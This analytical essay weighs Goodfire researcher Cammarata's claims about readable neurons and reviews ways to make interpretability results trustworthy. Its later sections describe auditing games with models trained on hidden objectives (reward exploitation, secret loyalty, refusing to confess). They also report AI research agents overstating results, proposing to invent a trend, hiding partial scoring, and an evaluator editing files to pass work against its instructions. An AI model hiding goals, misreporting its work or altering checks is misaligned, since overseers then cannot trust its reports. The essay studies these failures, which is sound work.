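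Training records test Cammarata's account better than labels for a neuron's final responses do. If a neuron's offshoots appear one at a time, each close to something the neuron already detected, that supports his account, because arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect that order. Cammarata says he has seen this growth everywhere he has looked, but a count of how many randomly chosen neurons did and didn't grow this way would be stronger evidence.

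### The case against superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks that run out of neurons store unrelated features together. Cammarata helped make this the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, and he now thinks it was wrong for InceptionV1.

Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the new version. He argues that if a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the problem should have remained, because the number of neurons didn't change.

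He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, the smaller networks would be expected to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

Finally, Cammarata reconsidered the circuit that first suggested superposition to him and Olah in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from those neurons. He now says that none do. He never saw another circuit like it and, as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

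These are substantial findings about a vision model, and Goodfire has put the retrained network online for anyone to browse. They are weaker evidence against superposition in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes superposition as a consequence of what a network's architecture permits, not as inevitable. On that view, changing the architecture might remove superposition, so Cammarata's success in cleaning up the last layer doesn't prove that the original network had none.

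Language models may also differ from image classifiers. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, superposition appeared when features were rare. A language model handles a huge number of rare names, phrases and facts, while InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about a thousand categories. Language models may therefore be more likely to share neurons between features, and we can't tell whether they do from an image model with readable neurons.

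Even if superposition is wrong, recursive generalisation could still be wrong too. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to become polysemantic. In one of them, the network has plenty of room and keeps its features completely separate, but each feature is a pattern across several neurons. Every neuron then takes part in several features, although nothing is in superposition.

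A newer test seems to favour the superposition account. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that polysemanticity emerged when researchers compressed a layer of 8,192 neurons, few of them active at once, into a layer of 1,024. The smaller layer closely reproduced the larger one's output, with an error of about 8% of the variation. However, the researchers trained it only to imitate the larger layer, so it could not learn broader concepts instead, as Cammarata's smaller vision models did. The two experiments therefore don't directly contradict each other.

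### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely repeated figures are about language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, classed about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity) as having one main job and another 7% or so as having two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4% of them. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, for GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project.

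| Share | Model | Share of what | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic label predicts the neuron's activity well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7% and 90% figures differ in the model, the unit and the standard of success, so they don't show a fiftyfold improvement. The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, which hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise between them can't come from models becoming easier to read. It must come from better tools, more effort or an easier standard. A cleaner model could account for at most the remaining 20 points.

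Even those 20 points are doubtful, because Cammarata counted poles in Qwen3-32B, not whole neurons. A neuron that responded to tax law when its activity was positive and to birdsong when its activity was negative would have two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles would have only one. If 90% of poles had a single job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single job at both poles, and in many of these the two jobs could be unrelated.

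A change in the standard of success probably explains much of the rise in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, one language model wrote a label for each neuron, then used only that label to guess how active the neuron would be on various texts. The neuron counted as interpretable if the guesses were close enough. The new standard, having "one main meaning", is often easier to meet. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to the Titanic but also, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, and that often fires when the next word is "boat". Guesses based on the label "Titanic" would miss many of these cases, so the neuron might well fail the 2023 test, but under the new standard it counts as having one main meaning and some related ones.

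Hindustan Times doesn't say that Cammarata applied the 2023 standard to his sample of 500 neurons, and its wording suggests that he didn't. If he used a different standard, his result is of little use for measuring progress since 2023. The sample was large enough, since chance alone would rarely move a result from 500 random neurons by more than 4 percentage points.

Other researchers who count neurons' meanings get very different answers. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down the conditions that make a neuron fire and sort them into clusters of similar meaning. In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, an early stage of this method found about five clusters per neuron. Cammarata studied a different model, so this doesn't contradict his result. He might also describe a neuron with five clusters as having one main job and four offshoots.

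Cammarata is open about most of this. He explains in a note that the figures depend on how many weak responses one counts and on what one considers "one thing". He adds that in the fairly small sets he has studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. When he and his colleagues examined a neuron's apparently unrelated functions, they almost always found a connection that their tools had missed. That may be true, but if only the neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures are rechecked, rechecking can raise the share judged not to be mixtures but cannot lower it.

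The note doesn't mention a baseline either. Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels often score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. Finding that 90% of poles have one main job would be far less impressive if the same audit found, say, 60% in a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights than if it found 5%.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) sets out what a reading of neurons needs before it counts as a measurement. Researchers should state which inputs they used, how much the reading changes with new inputs of the same kind, and how they checked that the numbers reflect the model. To compare two stages of a model's training, they should also state the smallest change they could detect. Wilam did this for Python code in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an untrained copy as the baseline, and takes no side on whether neurons or SAE features are better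 units. Cammarata's percentages are much rougher. He calls them a broad pointer and says he doesn't think a single score is very important.

He had removed the numbers from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without them, so he put a rough estimate back. It soon became one of the best-known parts of the essay. IBTimes UK and HeadTopics both contrasted it with the 2023 result without explaining that the two used different standards. The blogger thezvi warned readers that the two were not directly comparable.

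### From readable neurons to a readable network

Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, argues in four steps. First, networks learn in one way rather than two, at least nearly everywhere. Second, studying modern models directly therefore goes much better than most people expect. Third, the work gets easier as researchers explain more of the network. Fourth, this might be most of what interpretability needs, perhaps in the near term.

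The essay's results are observations of neurons, retrained vision models and rough counts. The first step is an interpretation of those results that extends a finding about image models to networks in general. The second is partly a result, but the third and fourth are mostly outlook. Cammarata calls the fourth "highly speculative", and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he distinguishes his observations from his explanations and his more speculative hopes. But the essay's title has no such qualification, and its subtitle includes the claim that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters".

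Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubted the later steps. Hindustan Times gives his worry as a joke, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more, so nobody could check every combination. Cammarata replies that explanations constrain each other, like the answers in a crossword. If he is right, researchers should find the second half of a network easier to explain than the first, which they could measure.

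*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) partly supports Nanda's concern. In the language models it examined, the same neurons helped process both grammar and meaning. The researchers could separate the two functions only by looking at patterns across many neurons. A complete list of what each neuron does might not reveal that division.

On the other hand, an independent group had already found a reason to study neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (first published in January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Researchers therefore don't need a second network to describe the computation with a small number of active parts. The result doesn't show that people can understand each part, so it supports Cammarata's method more than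 his percentages.

The essay also includes an experiment showing that a group of neurons mattered to one of Qwen3-32B's answers. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", which requires going from the film to its hero, Simba, and from him to Scar. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 91%.

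Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much an experiment like this can prove. He asked a much smaller Qwen model to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, he had found neurons that deal with the question. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so he had no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

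Yavuz then wrote riddles like Goodfire's and tried them on three small models. Each time, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer began with the intermediate name, such as "Simba", and changing random neurons never had this effect. A similar method therefore worked on other models, which is encouraging for Goodfire's result.

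However, Yavuz rarely needed all 12 neurons to change the preferred answer. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest group that did so had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Calling one such group "the *Lion King* neurons" would therefore overstate its role. The groups had much weaker effects on other riddles.

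Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute its result. The largest model he tested has about a twentieth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. He also found that alternative groups were less common when a model was confident of its answer, although he noticed this only after seeing some of the data. Qwen3-32B seems to have been quite confident about "Scar", so its 18 neurons may be harder to replace than the groups in his experiments.

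### Who was impressed?

The warmest reactions came from OpenAI. Ball called the day of the essay's release possibly "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An employee who posts as roon made a widely shared prediction about the essay's place in scientific history, and thought researchers could now start turning alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, into a normal science. Sam Altman, who used to be Cammarata's boss, wrote that he was very glad to see the work, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*.

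Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, said that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while specialists, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. The other named reactions mostly fit his description. Gao and Nanda work on interpretability, and Ball, roon and Altman work outside it.

But this is a handful of people, and not all the non-specialists were enthusiastic. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a critical parable, and Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, told readers to wait for peer review. The enthusiasm seems to have been strongest among non-specialists at one company, whose leaders had been talking to Goodfire that summer.

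OpenAI's interest in Goodfire can't be the whole explanation, because Gao works at OpenAI too. His lukewarm response is also informative because he would presumably have liked to hear that fully understanding neural networks was within reach. Ten months earlier, when Nanda's team gave up on that goal, he had argued that it was too soon to give up.

Specialists also had reasons to be unenthusiastic. Gao and Nanda have both worked on SAEs, which Cammarata considers mostly unnecessary, and people don't like hearing that years of their work weren't needed. They may also have known for some time that many neurons are readable, in which case the essay would have taught them less than it taught other readers. Their reactions would then be good evidence of how much the essay added to what the field already knew, but not of how surprising it was.

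Ball sounded much more certain in his first post than in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which he published within days of it. There he said that Cammarata "may well not be right", so someone who saw only the post would have overestimated his confidence.

### How much is Cammarata's own word worth?

Goodfire benefits if people believe interpretability will soon work, so Cammarata had a reason to be optimistic whether or not his findings were sound.

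He also had reasons not to write this essay. He had helped to produce both the 2020 paper and the 2023 result that he now says misled the field. In an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, the chief executive of his employer, Goodfire, discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with SAEs. The essay makes those breakthroughs look less necessary, so an employee who only wanted to promote the company could have chosen a different claim.

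But a researcher can also gain from reversing his view, because overturning a famous idea gets more attention than confirming it, and more still if the idea was partly his own. Ball reports that Cammarata had come away from his earlier work pessimistic about the field's prospects, which is better evidence in his favour than the reversal itself. His excitement now is more informative than the same words from someone who finds every interpretability result exciting.

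He was honest to call the essay a working hypothesis, but he risked little by doing so, since he can say he never claimed more if the idea fails. He risked more by making specific claims, such as that nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind, and by letting anyone inspect the retrained model. His record and openness are good reasons to believe he is sincere, but much weaker reasons to believe that the same explanation holds for nearly every neuron in a frontier model. After months of finding hidden patterns, a sincere researcher could easily overestimate how widely the explanation applies.

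### What changed by December?

In October, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that a famous piece of evidence for muddled neurons was weaker than the field had thought, and that many neurons were probably easier to read than the 2023 figure suggested. The outsider could also reasonably have expected more researchers to study neurons directly. The essay gave no good reason to think that people could now read 90% of what a language model does, or that they would soon be able to check one for deception.

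Evidence from the following weeks mostly supported that cautious view. The revision of 30 October softened the claim about the cat and car neuron. Yavuz's experiments showed that researchers can find influential groups of neurons in other models but should be careful when naming them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", which agrees with part of Cammarata's argument.

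Other researchers have kept working on the problem that Cammarata considers mostly solved. *MonoQPM* (late November 2026) still describes superposition and polysemanticity as a significant hurdle to understanding neurons. It studies a vision model in which superposition doesn't complicate the analysis, and it splits the model's polysemantic features into separate concepts. Its researchers, like Cammarata, treat polysemanticity as possible without superposition, but unlike him they think it needs untangling.

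The companion paper, which is supposed to cover the language-model experiments and models as large as Kimi K3, does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and no one seems to have repeated the audit of Qwen3-32B. The comparison that caused the most confusion would be fairly easy to settle, because GPT-2 XL is public and another team could score 500 of its neurons by both the 2023 standard and the new one.

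## What makes an early report easier to trust?

Cammarata's 90% figure would have been easier to judge if he had defined "one main job" before looking at the neurons, and if someone else had scored a copy of the model with random weights. Researchers in other fields have tried several such precautions, and a few interpretability teams have begun to use them, though the evidence that they work is uneven.

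### Fixing the test in advance

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers know their results. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers then have little reason to hide a disappointing result, and they can't easily choose among Gelman and Loken's forking paths to get a better one.

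*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A positive result is weak evidence for a hypothesis when nearly every hypothesis tested gets one. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true and 96% of them all get positive results. Even if every true hypothesis got one, 92% of the false ones must have too, so a positive result would raise the chance that a hypothesis is true only from 50% to 52%. If the overall rate were 44%, it could be that 80% of the true hypotheses and 8% of the false ones got positive results. A positive result would then raise the chance from 50% to 91%.

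But the two groups of papers may not have tested equally promising ideas. Scientists might choose a registered report to check an earlier finding they doubt, which would produce more negative results even if the format did not reduce bias. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor. Two years later, O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023) still found relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

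The main drawback is delay, which matters more to an interpretability team that can run an experiment in a week than to a psychologist who needs months to recruit volunteers. A team can get some of the benefit by setting its own pass marks before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a May preprint by an independent researcher, did this for a tiny language model trained to keep track of nested brackets. McCann described how the model worked, tested the description against four such marks, and then tried it on four more networks trained for the same task.

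| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the described algorithm and of the network | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174 (missed) | Three passed |
| Internal settings | Error below 0.001 | 0 | All failed (0.26–0.30) |
| Predicted and measured effects of overriding one part | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | All failed (0.52–0.69) |
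| Predicted and measured harm from removing one part | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

McCann reported the first result as a near miss instead of lowering the pass mark. But McCann explains in the preprint that the three passes on the original network are worthless as evidence, because the comparisons could hardly fail even with the pass marks fixed. McCann had planned to write the description separately from the network and to predict the effects with a quick approximation. The software for the description was unavailable and the approximation performed badly, so McCann used an annotated copy of the network as its own description and a prediction method that mathematically has to agree with the measurement.

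McCann discloses these substitutions in the body of the preprint but counts only a change to the training procedure as a deviation from the plan. The abstract describes the findings as "validated" with the four marks and leaves out the failures. A reader therefore needs to know both when the researcher set the mark and whether a wrong explanation could have failed the test. McCann checked the latter for the first test by deliberately damaging the part of the network that signals how deeply the brackets are nested, and the difference grew almost a thousandfold.

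### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A result can pass every test and still not support the interpretation. Researchers often change one part of a network, see the answer change, and conclude that this part produces the answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that the conclusion depends on assumptions that papers rarely state, such as that the change did not work by activating some other, normally dormant route. In May 2026 they proposed five requirements for interpretability papers:

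1. The abstract says whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it names the strategy for establishing one.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

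An early report is easier to trust when it states its assumptions. To credit the *Lion King* answer to 18 particular neurons, for example, Goodfire would have to state the assumption that no other group of neurons could do the same job. Yavuz later tested that assumption on smaller models. SAE researchers likewise assume that their features are the model's own units, rather than one of many ways to divide up its activity. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that calls this into question, because it found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Bricken's and Templeton's teams had never formally stated the assumption.

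To show how common the problem is, Lin and Liu examined ten hand-picked papers, which one person coded. None had a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The gap is probably real, but the second audit adds little evidence for it.

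Nobody has yet shown that these disclosures make interpretability papers more accurate. The precedent is economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions but still argue about them, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. The requirements add little work beyond a page or two of writing and some extra tests. Researchers may paste in the same paragraph every time, so Lin and Liu want reviewers to reject perfunctory statements.

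### Planting the answer

Results from blind auditing games are easier to trust because the correct answer is known, which it usually isn't in interpretability research. One team trains a hidden objective into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The auditors therefore can't steer their analysis towards the correct answer, and a plausible explanation fails if it doesn't match the objective that the first team trained in.

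In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train models. Four teams investigated the model, and three uncovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

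*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a standard test for comparing tools. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and were trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

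The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another AI model write many different openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

Nearly all the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so they had no obvious reason to want SAEs to do badly. The answer key would also have made it hard to exaggerate how well SAEs did. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a skilled person might get more out of an SAE.

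Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A fault that arises by accident may not resemble either kind of planted behaviour, so a tool that scores well in the game may not find real faults. The game also takes a lot of work to set up, since some of the behaviours required 40,000 invented documents each. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, which saves the next team much of that work.

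### Letting other people check

Independent replication can catch honest mistakes, lucky results and exaggeration without anyone having to decide which occurred. It is rare because scientists have few incentives to repeat other people's work or report negative results, as *Registered Reports* notes.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked some published interpretations while testing an AI research agent. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, a "previous-token" head. This means that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. On 150 samples of general text, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on one narrow task and may describe the head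 fairly well there, but it doesn't describe what the head usually does on general text.

A check can also start with the code. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reruns interpretability experiments and used it on 30 projects, ten of them by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. A missing software package could count as a failure, and one failure in any of three runs was enough, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. Some faults did matter, though. One human team had reported tests of how well its method resisted attacks, but its public code did not include them.

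In another case, the evaluator got a score of 0.72, better than the original project's 0.66. The AI agent that did the original work had scored only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this in its report.

These checks take little time compared with the research itself. People took 2.2 hours on average, and often more than three for human-written projects, which the evaluator checked in about an hour. But rerunning the code mainly tests the result, so someone who wants to test an interpretation usually has to design a new experiment, as Yavuz did.

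### Forecasts and funding

A researcher who expects a method to succeed can make a forecast that others can score, such as "I give a 70% chance that this will beat a linear probe on these three tasks by June". It takes a few minutes to write and is risky mainly for researchers whose methods don't work.

Even a short record of forecasts can expose serious overconfidence. If a researcher gives ten independent forecasts of 80% and only four come true, the average squared error is 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If each forecast really had an 80% chance of coming true, four or fewer would come true less than 1% of the time.

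There are few examples of interpretability researchers forecasting their own results. Casper's ten predictions had probabilities and clear outcomes, but they were about another team's paper. Amodei's goal for 2027 concerns his own company and has a date, but it has no probability, and people may disagree about whether a tool "reliably" detects "most" problems. The survey of NeurIPS authors suggests that many researchers would forecast badly at first. Employers might then discourage forecasting, or researchers might forecast only what they already know.

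Funders can also make their support less dependent on good news. A funder could pay for a test in advance and require the team to publish whatever it finds, much as a journal does with a registered report. The antidepressant trials suggest this would help, since most of the sponsorship effect came from unfavourable trials that never reached a journal. The team would still have some incentive to report good news, because it will eventually want another grant. A funder that pays the same for any result also has less power to reward good work.

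Two of the teams above published unwelcome results without such an arrangement. Haklay's team published doubts about how the field checks its explanations, even though several members had support from Coefficient Giving. Sheshadri's team published poor results for a method that Anthropic had promoted. But these cases can't show how many unwelcome results stay unpublished.

### Do AI agents remove the human motive?

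AI agents now run many interpretability experiments. An agent has no career to protect, so it might seem to judge its own results more neutrally than a person would.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth after people had helped tone down its claims. The agents repeatedly reported success despite clear failures and described ordinary work as "the first ever paper" on a subject. In one case they tested a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless.

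Trehan and Chopra suspect the cause is training that rewards models for being agreeable. They also noticed that the agents judged experiments from their own summary reports instead of the raw records. Four attempts are too few to show how common the problem is, and none of them was an interpretability project. The agents also used 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

However, interpretability researchers have seen the same behaviour. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's own agents as "biased toward optimism". When one could not download a dataset, it proposed to draw the trend it expected. Others accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. In Bai and colleagues' tests, one agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative score means the circuit pushed slightly towards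 the wrong answer.

Goodfire uses a second agent as a critic, and expects many of these faults to fade as models improve. But a critic can share the bias. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the team had to restrict its access. The finished version agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but the experts were three of the paper's own authors, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Chenhao Tan, another member of the team, said in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting agents' work, rather than getting them to run experiments.

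An agent may also be able to give the published answer from memory. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could list the parts of one famous circuit and their functions without running any experiments. If the agent then "rediscovers" the circuit, it has not independently confirmed the finding. But the agent did rely partly on its experimental data, since its accuracy fell sharply when the team replaced more than about 70% of that data with scrambled data.

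People still decide which agents to run and which results to announce, so their motives still matter. Goodfire recommends setting several agents to work on the same open question, because one useful insight justifies the whole effort. That is a sensible way to find ideas, but every extra agent adds another chance of making a false discovery by luck. Goodfire also counts agreement among agents as replication, although agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

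### Would strict rules stifle exploration?

Interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Goodfire argues that the most ambitious research questions "cannot be reduced to a checklist of steps". If reviewers had demanded a fixed hypothesis, Cammarata might never have spent months looking at neurons to see what they had in common.

Setting the criteria for success in advance can also commit a team to a bad measure. Before Heap and colleagues tried automatic label scores on random networks, a team might reasonably have promised to count its SAE as a success if the features scored well, and a worthless method could have met that standard.

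Researchers can avoid most of this by labelling exploratory work as exploratory. They can look at anything in any order, report the pattern that surprised them, and say that they have not yet tested it. Lin and Liu's requirements would not apply to a paper that only describes what its researchers saw. If the researchers later want to claim more, they can set a pass mark and test the pattern on new texts or another model. This is easier in interpretability than in psychology, because new texts cost almost nothing.

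Researchers can still explore after setting pass marks. McCann says the pass marks prompted the preprint's main idea, that separately trained networks compute the same thing in rotated internal coordinates. McCann formed this idea after seeing the description fail on other networks and trying to explain why, so the original pass marks don't test it and it needs its own tests.

Labels only help if readers see them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* colours its main citations by whether the work has been formally published, so readers can see this at a glance. Cammarata explained the limits of his 90% in a note, which was easy to miss. A team that wants its label to stay with the result when people repeat it should put the label in the title or next to the number people are most likely to quote.
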